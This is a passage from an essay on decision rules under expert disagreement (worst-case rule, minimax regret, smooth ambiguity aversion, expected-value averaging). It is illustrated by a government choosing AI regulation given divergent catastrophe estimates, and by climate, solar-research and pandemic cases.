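Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly qualifies. Some of its possible effects are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt change. To gauge the forgone gains, Gardiner cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay a doubling of American income per person from 2060 to 2062.

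The government in the example only partly meets these conditions. It has reason to doubt its probabilities, and a catastrophe is surely unacceptable. But maximin is most attractive when the cautious option guarantees a tolerable result, and on C's figures the moratorium still leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe. It is also debatable whether the government cares little about the gains it would forgo, since on A's figures the moratorium is about 59 units worse than doing nothing. Gardiner's conditions therefore support the worst-case rule less firmly here than they would if some policy removed the danger with little loss.

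Some critics think the principle adds nothing even where the conditions hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Greg Bognar's argument that treating all outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value gives the same advice in those cases and also works in others. The reply is that the equal probabilities would be invented and would give decision makers a false sense of control. *There is no core to precaution* argues instead that no single decision rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation match it better. A government can still use the worst-case rule despite these objections, but they make it harder to defend the rule by appealing to a principle the government has already signed.

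### Remote dangers and rival catastrophes

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose a person with a dull job gets an offer of a much better one in another city, but would have to fly there. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so under maximin the person should turn the offer down. The same reasoning would rule out crossing a street, because any remote danger that is bad enough outweighs every ordinary benefit.

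This is a decisive objection to Wald's maximin as a general guide to life, but the worst-case rule can avoid it. Suppose the new job is worth 100 units, death is a loss of a million units, and the highest credible estimate of the chance of a crash is one in a million. Even on that estimate, the expected value of accepting is about 99, so the person should take the job.

A single alarmist among the experts can change the recommendation. If one adviser puts the chance of a crash at one in a thousand, the worst expected value falls to about −900 and the person stays at home. Likewise, if 99 experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%, the rule still recommends a moratorium. Averaging the estimates gives only 0.3%, which favours no new regulation. An expert who knows that one high estimate can decide the outcome has a reason to exaggerate, and a government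 that follows the rule may see no value in research that could correct that estimate.

Defenders of the rule therefore need to limit which probabilities are included in the set. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is one such limit, although people will disagree about which threats are realistic. An estimate like Expert C's would be hard to exclude as eccentric, because a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction at 12% or more.

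Statisticians can sometimes use data to decide which possibilities the worst-case rule should consider. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the parameter values that a statistical test does not reject. In its illustration, two policies both yield about 20 units at the best estimate of an uncertain parameter. Across the values not rejected at the 90% level, the first policy yields between 5.8 and 68.7 units and the second between 16.4 and 23.8, so the second is better under the worst-case rule. Others can check which values the test rejects, though someone still has to choose the 90%. Nobody can run such a test on C's 20%, because it is a degree of belief rather than an estimate from a sample.

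A harder problem arises when both action and inaction might cause a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, rules out every option because regulation also creates risks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that most versions of the principle cover only severe harms and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal.

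The worst-case rule avoids this paralysis because it always produces a ranking. Suppose Expert D joins the panel and agrees with A about AI, but sees a 10% chance that a moratorium would cause a different catastrophe of the same size, perhaps by delaying a defence against a pandemic. The moratorium's worst expected loss rises to 160, so the rule now favours safeguards, whose worst expected loss is 110. Any figure above about 5% from D would have changed the outcome. But the government is now judging safeguards by C's beliefs and the moratorium by D's, and its comparison of the two options matches neither expert's beliefs. The ranking also depends on which dangers someone has mentioned, so a government that searches much harder for the risks of inaction than for the risks of precaution will get a biased answer.

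A government can also be cautious without adopting the most pessimistic probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes aversion to ambiguity, which leads people to act as if the probabilities were unfavourable, from avoidance of risk, which leads them to give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) defends risk avoidance for climate policy. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they will accept, and Buchak argues that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

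In one of Buchak's illustrations, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome. If the government does this with its average estimate of 8.4%, the 91.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe under no new rules counts as only 84%. The weighted losses are then 160 for no new rules, 92 for safeguards and 77 for the moratorium, so the government would choose the moratorium, as it would under the worst-case rule. But with 99 experts at 0.1% and one at 20%, the losses are 6 for no new rules, 13 for safeguards and 61 for the moratorium, so the lone pessimist no longer determines the choice and the government would choose no new rules. The method needs a single starting probability, so the government would first have to combine its experts' estimates, by averaging them or in some other way.

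## Choosing the option that would be least regretted

Under the worst-case rule, the government judges each policy by all the losses that Expert C predicts, including those that no policy on its list could prevent. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axiom Ellsberg's respondents broke, suggested in 1951 that the decision maker count only the avoidable part of a loss, which is the option's regret.

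### From states of the world to experts

Savage's version uses no probabilities. The decision maker lists the possible states of the world and works out the loss L(a, s) from each option a in each state s. Subtracting the smallest loss that any option would have produced in that state gives the regret, and the largest of these figures is the option's maximum regret:

R(a) = max over s of [L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s)]

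Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest R.

Suppose the government considers two states. Adding no new rules would lead to a catastrophe in the dangerous state but not in the safe one. In the dangerous state, no new rules, safeguards and the moratorium lose 1,000, 510 and 160 units on average, because safeguards still fail half the time and the moratorium a tenth of the time. In the safe state, they lose 0, 10 and 60. The maximum regrets are therefore 840, 350 and 60, so the rule selects the moratorium, no matter how unlikely everyone thinks the dangerous state is.

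A government whose experts have supplied probabilities can use them by asking which expert might be right instead of which state might be true. If L(a, i) is the expected loss of option a under expert i's probabilities, then

R(a) = max over i of [L(a, i) − min over b of L(b, i)]

The lowest expected losses are 1 for Expert A, 35 for Expert B and 80 for Expert C. Subtracting them gives these regrets:

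| Policy | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 15 | 120 | 120 |
| Mandatory safeguards | 9.5 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| Moratorium | 59.1 | 30 | 0 | 59.1 |

This rule selects safeguards because their largest possible regret is smaller than that of any other option. It arises if C is right, because the government should then have imposed the moratorium. The moratorium's largest regret arises if A is right, because the government would have spent 60 units on a danger that hardly existed.

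Minimax regret depends on both A's and C's estimates, whereas the worst-case rule depends on C's alone. A's low estimate counts against the moratorium, just as C's high estimate counts against the alternatives. The moratorium would win only if C's estimate rose above about 27%. Expert B's estimate still has no effect on the result.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give another reason to prefer minimax regret to the worst-case rule. In some disasters, every plan does almost equally badly. A planner who uses the worst-case rule would pick whichever plan is slightly better in the disaster, even if another is far better in all other circumstances. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did modestly better, with an average cost of 0.329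 compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

Minimax regret is still sensitive to extreme views. Britain's electricity system operator has used the rule to recommend how much generating capacity to secure. For the winter of 2019–20, it considered 19 scenarios, and Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme alone determined the result, 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of technical experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

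### How an unchosen option can change the choice

The main defect of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the government's choice even if it doesn't choose the new option. Suppose officials propose a programme to build defences against dangerous AI. It costs 75 units and prevents any catastrophe, and if the danger is real, the government earns 150 units by selling the defences abroad. The programme's expected loss is about 75 units by Expert A's estimate, 68 by Expert B's and 45 by Expert C's.

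| Policy | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 15 | 155 | 155 |
| Mandatory safeguards | 9.5 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Moratorium | 59.1 | 30 | 35 | **59.1** |
| Defence programme | 74 | 33 | 0 | 74 |

The programme lowers the best available loss on C's figures from 80 to 45, which adds 35 units to every other policy's regret under C. The largest regret of safeguards rises to 65. The moratorium's regret under C rises only from zero to 35, so its largest regret stays at 59.1. The moratorium now wins, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI and the government isn't going to build the defences.

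The result looks even stranger when the policies are compared in pairs. If the moratorium and safeguards were the only options, safeguards would win, with a largest regret of 30 against 49.6 for the moratorium. The defence programme would beat each of the other three policies one on one, yet it comes third when all four are available.

This lets people manipulate the decision. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in one scenario, someone can make it win by adding another option with suitable costs. Suppose a lobbyist who wants no new rules adds an industrial scheme to the original three policies. Expert A expects the scheme to gain the country 119 units, while B and C expect it to lose 200. The largest regrets become 120 for no new rules, 129.5 for safeguards, 165 for the scheme and 179.1 for the moratorium, so no new rules wins. Anderson and Zachary warn that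 firms could exploit this when a planner chooses among projects the firms propose. They suggest measuring each option against the median option instead of the best, since one extreme proposal affects the median less.

### Stoye's axioms and the dispute over the menu

The principle that minimax regret breaks is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that adding an option never change the choice among the existing ones. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, sets out what a decision maker must accept instead. Anderson and Zachary count eight axioms, two of which replace the principle with weaker conditions:

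- If every existing option has a guaranteed outcome, a new option cannot change the choice unless the decision maker chooses the new one.
- The same holds if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

The second condition covers the policy of safeguards plus duplicate paperwork, which could never alter the decision. It doesn't cover the defence programme, because that is the best option on the list by C's figures.

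In return, the decision maker can keep the classical independence axiom, which the worst-case rule has to weaken. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the government's chosen policy or a fixed fallback takes effect. Under the axiom, this should not change which policy the government chooses. It doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, because the fallback adds the same loss to every option and cancels out when regret is calculated. It can change the choice under the worst-case rule, because the fallback may act as a hedge. As Halpern and Leung point out in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2018), maximising expected value satisfies both the independence axiom and the principle about added options, while the worst-case rule satisfies only the principle about added options and minimax regret satisfies only the axiom.

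Changing how regrets are combined does not make the rule immune to added options, unless the rule becomes equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove this for three or more options and for any rule that combines an option's regrets into a continuous score that never falls when a regret rises. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that a person who minimises regret has no fixed ranking of options and needs a separate answer for each set of available options.

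In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered it a very serious objection to minimax regret that an undesirable strategy can influence the choice among the others. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff offered only an intuition and never showed that minimax regret makes anyone worse off. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good result from the crops available, and has no reason to care whether the choice would be consistent with one made from a different list.

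The reply is persuasive when circumstances fix the list of options, as they do for a doctor choosing between two licensed drugs. It is weaker in politics, where people with a stake in the result can propose options. It also doesn't explain why the defence programme should count in favour of the moratorium. With or without the programme, safeguards are 49.6 units better than the moratorium on A's figures, 30 better on B's and 30 worse on C's.

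Another difficulty arises when an option disappears. If the government lets the defence programme lapse, it could measure regret only against the remaining options and switch back to safeguards, or it could keep the lapsed programme in the comparison and stay with the moratorium. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show that keeping forgone options in the comparison prevents such reversals as long as no new information arrives. Their example is a student who keeps planning to study tomorrow. When new information does arrive, the decision maker's beliefs must meet further conditions. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) extends Stoye's result to that setting by adding an axiom that applies the sure-thing principle to incoming data.

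### Giving less weight to less credible experts

Ordinary minimax regret gives an eccentric expert as much say as a reliable one. Halpern and Leung address this by giving each probability distribution a weight α between 0 and 1, with the most credible getting 1. For a panel of experts, the rule becomes

R(a) = max over i of [αᵢ × regret of a under expert i]

If every weight is 1, this is the unweighted rule. If all weights but one fall to zero, it is the same as maximising expected value under the remaining expert's probabilities. When evidence arrives, the decision maker multiplies each weight by the probability that expert had given to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is again 1.

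Halpern and Leung give the example of a bakery robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes and breaks either one or ten of them. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake, so carrying on is worth 10,000 units if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth nothing either way, and opening the box to check before deciding takes 4,999 units off the result. With equal weights on the two possibilities, checking has a largest regret of 4,999 and the other two options 10,000, so the robot should check. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has a probability of 90% if one is broken but only about 35% if ten are, so the weight on ten falls from 1 to about 0.39. The largest regret of carrying on falls to about 3,900, which is now the lowest of the three, so the robot should carry on.

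The government could use the same method to learn from events. Suppose that A puts the chance of a serious but limited AI accident in any year at 20%, B at 40% and C at 80%, and that their estimates of catastrophe stay the same whatever happens. The weights all start at 1.

| What happens | Weights of A, B, C | No new rules | Safeguards | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in the first year | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 120 | 30 | **15** |
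| One year without an accident | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 30 | **9.5** | 59.1 |
| Two years without an accident | 1, 0.56, 0.06 | **8.4** | 9.5 | 59.1 |

The last three columns show each policy's largest weighted regret. Because the weights respond to evidence, an alarming or complacent expert can lose influence while staying on the panel. But Halpern and Leung warn that this updating is appropriate only if the process that generates the observations is stable. Two years without incident from today's AI systems may be weak evidence about the systems that replace them.

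They also define regret differently, measuring it against the best option in each state, whereas the government measures it against the best policy under each expert. With equal weights and the two states used earlier, their definition gives largest expected regrets of about 168 for no new rules, 78 for safeguards and 60 for the moratorium, so the government would choose the moratorium. On C's figures, a government with perfect foresight would impose the moratorium only if the danger were real, and its expected loss would be 32 instead of 80. In a dispute between experts, it seems fairer to compare a policy with what the government would have done had it known which expert to trust, since nobody can give it perfect foresight.

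### Manski's case for using the rule in public policy

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) recommends minimax regret for cases where the evidence cannot single out one theory. He starts from partial identification, the study of what can be learned when data and credible assumptions only narrow a quantity to a range. Suppose 60% of patients receive a drug and 70% of those recover. Nobody can observe how the other 40% would have fared on it, so if everyone had taken the drug, the recovery rate could have been anything from 42% to 82%. A larger sample of the same kind would not narrow that range. Stronger assumptions would narrow it, but fewer people would believe the result.

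When several theories fit the evidence, researchers often choose one, perhaps the simplest, and report an exact prediction. Manski calls this "incredible certitude" and argues that a policymaker need not accept any single theory. The policymaker can treat all the theories that fit as possibly true and choose the option that is never too far from the best, whichever theory is correct.

Suppose treatment A would cure between 50% and 60% of patients and treatment B between 45% and 85%. The worst-case rule selects A, because A's lowest possible cure rate is 50% and B's is 45%. But choosing A could result in a cure rate up to 35 percentage points lower than B's, if A is at its worst and B at its best, while choosing B could result in one at most 15 points lower than A's. Minimax regret therefore selects B. If the planner can split the patients, minimax regret assigns 70% to B and 30% to A, which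 cuts the largest possible shortfall to 10.5 points.

Manski also prefers regret to the statistical tests used to approve medical treatments. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Manski sees no reason why patients should tolerate the second error so much more than the first, regardless of how much harm each would do. In a trial, the regret of a decision procedure is the probability that it selects the wrong treatment multiplied by the resulting harm, so both errors are weighted by their consequences.

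This argument is strongest where data limit the range of possibilities, as in the drug example. No similar data limit the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the government treated every probability from 0 to 1 as possible, the maximum regrets would be 840, 350 and 60, the same as in Savage's original version, and it would choose the moratorium. It gets a more discriminating answer only by trusting its experts to set the limits. Manski accepts that the rule cannot deal with possibilities nobody has listed, and claims only that its choices are reasonable, not that they are optimal.

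### Climate policy under a hundred models

Climate economists have used minimax regret since at least 1999, when Loulou and Kanudia applied it to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Early studies mostly varied a few numbers within a single model. Iverson's 2012 study, for instance, used three values for how strongly the climate responds to emissions and three for how much damage warming does. In 2021 Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied the rule across several climate models, on the grounds that nobody could show which was best.

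Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built a much larger set of 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining published components: five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, they found the path of emissions cuts from 2020 to 2300 that gave the highest expected welfare, averaging over the uncertain numbers inside that model. They then tested each of the 100 paths in all 100 models and recorded how far it fell short of the best path for that model. The models here correspond to the experts in the government's table.

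This design avoids some of the trouble with added options. The list already contains the best path for every model, so a new path cannot raise the regret of the others and could change the result only if it were itself chosen. A government could do the same by asking each expert to propose the best feasible policy before it compares the proposals, although people could still argue about what is feasible.

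The path with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and then quickly begins removing more carbon dioxide than the economy emits. About 80% of the candidate paths reach net zero after 2050, and 30% reach it after 2100. Under the path with the smallest maximum regret, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

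For comparison, Rennels and colleagues gave all 100 models equal weight and looked for the path with the highest average welfare. That path reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. They conclude that averaging models may lead to higher emissions and temperatures than aversion to regret would.

When the researchers ranked the 100 candidates by average regret instead of maximum regret, the winner also reached zero in 2050. But minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare if the options, weights and units are the same, because the best achievable welfare in each model is a constant. Some of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from differences in how they set up the two calculations. For example, they searched for the equal-weight path separately instead of picking it from the 100 candidates.

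The study gives clearer evidence of why regret favours fast cuts. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret from emitting too much is fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. The highest regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth persistently instead of reducing output one year at a time. The researchers had to cap the effects in one such damage estimate because it predicted that, over several centuries, cold countries would gain thousands of times their normal output. A few contested models strongly influence the answer, as the extreme scenarios do in British electricity planning. The study also assumes that governments fix their path at the start and never revise it as they learn.

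## Adjusting the degree of caution when scientific models conflict

Under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret, the most extreme estimates determine the government's choice, and Expert B has no influence. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a rule that takes every expert's estimate into account and lets the decision maker choose how heavily to penalise disagreement between them.

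### How the rule works

The decision maker first works out an option's expected value under each expert's probabilities, then uses a curve, φ, to convert each expected value into a score. The last step is to average the scores, with a weight μ on each expert for how likely that expert is to be right:

V(f) = μ₁φ(E₁[u(f)]) + … + μₙφ(Eₙ[u(f)])

Here Eᵢ[u(f)] is the expected value of option f under expert i's probabilities. The option with the highest V wins.

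If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same answer as averaging the experts' probabilities and maximising expected value. If φ flattens as values rise, a loss under one expert's figures lowers the score by more than an equal gain under another's raises it. An option whose expected value varies between experts then scores lower than one with the same average and no variation. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to the worst-case rule.

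In a working-paper version, Klibanoff and colleagues explain why someone might want a curved φ. A manager guesses that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. The manager knows much less about this chance than about a 20% chance in a lottery with known odds, and may want to be more cautious about it. The curvature of φ measures that extra caution.

The smooth model also separates beliefs from attitudes. The weights represent what the government believes about its experts, and φ represents how much it dislikes ambiguity, so two ministers can agree on the weights and see that they differ only in caution. Under the worst-case rule, an outsider cannot tell whether a government that uses a wide set of probabilities knows very little or is just very cautious.

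### Penalised losses for the three policies

Klibanoff and colleagues single out an exponential curve, which represents constant ambiguity aversion: adding the same certain loss to every option never changes the choice. When the experts have equal weights, converting the result back into units of loss gives

penalised loss = θ ln(mean of exp(loss/θ))

where exp(x) is e to the power x and ln is the natural logarithm. A smaller θ means more caution. For safeguards, the expected losses are 10.5, 35 and 110. With θ = 100, the three exponentials are 1.11, 1.42 and 3.00, their mean is 1.845, and 100 times the logarithm of that is 61.2. The table gives the other scores, with the lowest in each column in bold.

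| Policy | Plain average (θ very large) | θ = 100 | θ = 50 | θ = 10 | Worst case (θ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 83.7 | 120.9 | 148.4 | 189.0 | 200 |
| Mandatory safeguards | **51.8** | **61.2** | 70.4 | 99.0 | 110 |
| Moratorium | 68.4 | 68.7 | **69.1** | **72.1** | **80** |

The choice changes from safeguards to the moratorium when θ falls below about 55. The moratorium's score barely changes between θ = 100 and θ = 50 because the experts nearly agree about its expected loss. When the experts' figures differ by much less than θ, the penalty is roughly their variance divided by 2θ. At θ = 50, the penalty is 18.6 units for safeguards and 0.7 for the moratorium.

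Expert B's estimate now affects the result. At θ = 50, safeguards would narrowly win again if that estimate fell from 5% to 1%. A lone pessimist has less influence than under the worst-case rule. With 99 experts at 0.1% and one at 20%, the government would add no rules at θ = 100 and require safeguards at θ = 50. It would choose the moratorium only if θ were below about 11. Unlike under minimax regret, a rejected proposal cannot change the result, because each policy's score depends only on its own losses.

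The choice also depends on the size of the stakes. Doubling every loss has the same effect as halving θ, so a government with θ = 100 would switch to the moratorium if all the losses doubled. This fits the person Ellsberg imagined, who trusts a best guess for pennies but not for large sums. It also means that a government cannot reuse a value of θ from a small problem in a large one without reconsidering it. Macroeconomists interpret the same formula as distrust of a single model, and that interpretation brought it into the study of central banks.

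### Explaining θ to the public

Few voters could say whether θ should be 50 or 100, but they could answer a question whose answer implies a value of θ. Suppose two equally credible experts assess a policy, and one expects it to cost nothing while the other expects it to cost 100 units. What certain cost would be just as bad? Someone who averages the two estimates would answer 50. An answer of 62 corresponds to θ = 100, and 72 to θ = 50. In the example, the moratorium is the better choice for anyone whose answer is above about 70, so a minister who wants it on these grounds would have to defend an answer that high.

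Economists have also estimated ambiguity aversion from laboratory bets, but a person's attitude to a small private bet is weak evidence of how cautious a government should be with other people's lives and money. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, use such an estimate but recommend reporting results for a range of values, which is more candid than relying on one. If the preferred policy changes within that range, however, the government still has to choose. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, similarly points out that sensitivity analysis in climate economics does not give policymakers a unique robust choice.

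Berger, Berger and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis*, suggest using formal rules to check judgment. They write about the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on conflicting epidemic models. A policymaker can reach a tentative decision using intuition, advice and the available models, then ask whether any formal rule would justify it, and should reconsider if none does. They add that a rule that justifies the decision can later help to explain it to an inquiry, or to residents who want to know why their neighbourhood stayed in lockdown when others did not.

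The check constrains the government somewhat in the example. With equal weights, safeguards score better than adding no new rules at every value of θ, so the government could not use θ to justify adding none. But if it had already settled on either safeguards or the moratorium, it could find a θ to support that choice. The check would be stricter if the government published θ before seeing the scores and used the same value in comparable decisions. UChicago News' *How embracing uncertainty can help policymakers during a pandemic* argues that explaining the reasons and uncertainties behind a policy can also build confidence in a leader's good faith.

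### The objection to precise weights

A government would use this rule because it could not settle on one probability of catastrophe, but the rule requires a precise weight for every expert. Equal weights on A, B and C imply an average probability of 8.4%. A critic can say that the government should use the 8.4% if it can defend those weights, and that it gains nothing by adding a curve if it can't.

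The weights can decide the outcome. If A and B split the weight not given to C equally, the moratorium wins under plain averaging only when C's weight is above 57%. That threshold falls to 44% at θ = 100 and 32% at θ = 50. At θ = 50, a minister could reverse the decision by cutting C's weight from 33% to 31%, and no evidence about the experts could justify or rule out that change.

Millner and colleagues reply that some weighting is probably unavoidable if the decision maker wants to use the information in rival models. They consider it a mistake to treat the weights as if they were as well founded as the probabilities each model derives from data. A curved φ keeps the two distinct, whereas plain averaging multiplies them together.

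This is a good reply when each model's probabilities rest on data and only the weights are guesswork. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide axioms for the smooth model and study a special case in which the decision maker believes that observation could reveal the true probabilities. The weights then concern a question that evidence could in principle settle. The reply is much weaker for AI catastrophe. Expert A's 0.1% is a degree of belief, like the government's weight on A, and no run of similar cases will show which expert had the right probability. It is hard to see why the government should penalise uncertainty about which expert is right but not the uncertainty within each expert's estimate.

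### Letting the weights vary

A decision maker who distrusts precise weights can test a range of them. Athanassoglou and Bosetti did this for European Union spending on solar energy research in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree* (2014). Fourteen experts estimated the cost of solar electricity in 2030 if the EU kept spending $165 million every five years, raised that amount by 50%, or doubled it. An economic model converted each possible cost into a benefit for the EU, ranging from zero at costs above 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to about $190 billion at 2 cents.

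Athanassoglou and Bosetti start by weighting the 14 experts equally, then allow every weighting within a distance b of equal weights, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences from 1/14. One expert's weight can reach about 22% when b is 0.15, and 100% when b is at its maximum of 0.96. They score each spending level by a weighted average of its worst and best expected payoffs over the permitted weightings, as in Hurwicz's rule. The table shows the net payoffs in billions of dollars, with b at its maximum in the last two columns.

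| Research spending | Equal weights | Worst weighting | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| Increased by half | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | about 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

Doubling the budget ranked first for most combinations of b and caution. Keeping it unchanged ranked first only when both were very high, and increasing it by half never did. This strongly supports doubling the budget if the panel was well chosen, but for three of the 14 experts, doubling would never have been the best choice on their estimates alone.

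The method is related to the smooth model but does not apply it. Athanassoglou and Bosetti avoided the smooth model because it assumes that a decision does not change the experts' probabilities, whereas research spending is meant to change the cost of solar power. The AI example does not have this problem because the experts disagree only about the chance of catastrophe without new rules and agree on how each policy would change that chance.

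Limiting the weights too tightly can exclude the correct view. Suppose one expert thinks a tank of water is freezing, another thinks it is boiling, and one of them must be right. A small b allows only mixtures of the two views, which treat both freezing and boiling as possible, and excludes each expert's view on its own. Athanassoglou and Bosetti say that in such cases b should be large enough to include each expert's unmixed opinion. They also say their method can help people who reject ambiguity aversion test whether a decision based on equal weights would stay the same if those weights changed modestly.

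### Twenty estimates of climate sensitivity

Climate policy suits the smooth model better because many of the rival estimates come from physical models and measurements. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, call climate change an "out-of-sample" problem because the world has not yet warmed enough to test the models' long-range predictions properly.

Millner and colleagues took 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They weighted the distributions equally because they had no objective way to rank them. Most of the historical temperature record had already gone into producing the distributions, so it could not serve as an independent test. Equal weighting is a convention here, and because the studies overlapped in their evidence, it may count some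 of that evidence several times.

The researchers then used DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, to compare business as usual with a policy to limit carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level. They measured the policy's benefit as the percentage increase in a constant level of consumption that would raise welfare by the same amount. Their scale of ambiguity aversion starts at 0, which means plain averaging, and they used 10 to represent an averse decision maker.

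The results depended on how much damage severe warming was assumed to do. In the standard version of DICE, 5°C of warming costs 6.5% of world output, and ambiguity aversion made almost no difference to the value of cutting emissions. The economist Martin Weitzman had proposed a steeper damage curve, which matches DICE at 2.5°C but rises to 25% of output at 5°C. With that curve and a low discount rate, the benefit of the policy rose from about 20% with plain averaging to about 45% with an ambiguity aversion of 10.

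These figures show that caution can matter a great deal, but only if one accepts the steep damage curve. Millner and colleagues did not include the two curves in the set of rival models and weight them, because they thought nobody had credible probabilities for the damage. The method therefore left out a dispute that affected the answer more than the one it included. Cai describes two later models that go further. In one, by Rudik (2020), the decision maker distrusts the model and learns about climate damage over time. The other, by Zhao and colleagues (2023), includes lasting disasters.

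The original study also could not model learning. *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010), an earlier version of it, estimates that updating 20 distributions and their weights would add 59 variables, too many for conventional methods. The researchers instead considered two extremes, one in which the ambiguity disappears after 30 years and one in which it never does. They also compared two fixed emissions paths rather than searching for the best one, so their results show how much more a cautious government should value this policy, but not how far it should cut emissions.

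### When caution favours the less strict policy

In the climate study and the AI example, more caution favours the stricter policy, but the rule does not always have this effect. Millner and colleagues show that greater ambiguity aversion moves the decision maker towards policies whose expected value varies less between models. Emissions cuts narrow the gap between models if they do the most good in the models that predict the worst outcomes, so a more cautious government then makes deeper cuts. It makes shallower cuts if they do the least good in those models.

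A change to the AI example reverses the effect. Suppose all three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% but disagree about the cost of the moratorium, which A puts at 10 units, B at 20 and C at 150. The moratorium's expected losses are then 25, 35 and 165, with an average of 75. All three put the expected loss of safeguards at 85. A government that averages the experts' figures would impose the moratorium. At θ = 100, the moratorium's score rises to 97.0 and the score for safeguards stays at 85, so the more cautious government chooses safeguards, the weaker policy.

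In the solar study, the most pessimistic weighting implies that research spending achieves nothing, so a decision maker who considered only the worst case would spend as little as possible. For climate policy as a whole, Millner and colleagues expect caution to favour deeper emissions cuts, because even a very expensive programme would cost far less than extreme warming. This conclusion depends on how they judge the size of two uncertainties, the cost of cuts and the damage from warming, and someone who feared that rapid cuts would cause economic collapse would disagree.

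Cai reports a similar result for risk aversion, where the probabilities are known. In models with uncertain long-run growth, greater risk aversion can raise or lower the social cost of carbon (the harm done by one more unit of emissions), depending on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. When the uncertainty is about a climate tipping point, greater risk aversion always raises the social cost of carbon.

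It was harder to tell whether closing schools during the pandemic was the cautious choice. By the end of April 2020, 191 countries had closed their schools nationwide, although, as Berger and colleagues explain, the evidence that this would help was weak. Closures might slow infection between children and delay the peak in hospital demand, but they might also increase infection between children and adults and keep health workers at home to look after their families. A government that wanted to be cautious first had to find out whether the models disagreed more about the results of closing schools or of keeping them open.

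## Should one simply average the experts and maximise expected value?

A government that uses the worst-case rule, minimax regret or a curved φ treats disagreement between experts as more than ordinary uncertainty. Many decision theorists consider this a mistake. They think that which expert is right is one more uncertain fact, and that the government should handle it like any other by weighting the experts, averaging their estimates and choosing the policy with the lowest expected loss. If the experts get equal weight, that policy is safeguards.

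### The case for a single probability

Someone rolls a die to pick one of three urns, in which 0.1%, 5% and 20% of the balls are red, and then draws a ball. The chance of red is about 8.4%, and a player who loses money on red has no reason to care that this figure comes from three different urns. The government is in the same position, except that it has to judge for itself how much weight to give each expert. Supporters of averaging don't think this matters much, since Expert B's 5% is also a judgement.

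They add that the government cannot avoid taking a position on the probability. If it imposes the moratorium, it acts as if it believed the chance of catastrophe was above 12.5%, so it may as well state that belief and let others challenge it. Also, if each expert turned out to be right in a third of many similar decisions, a government that always followed the cautious worst-case rule would lose about 16.5 units more per decision, on average, than one that used equal weights.

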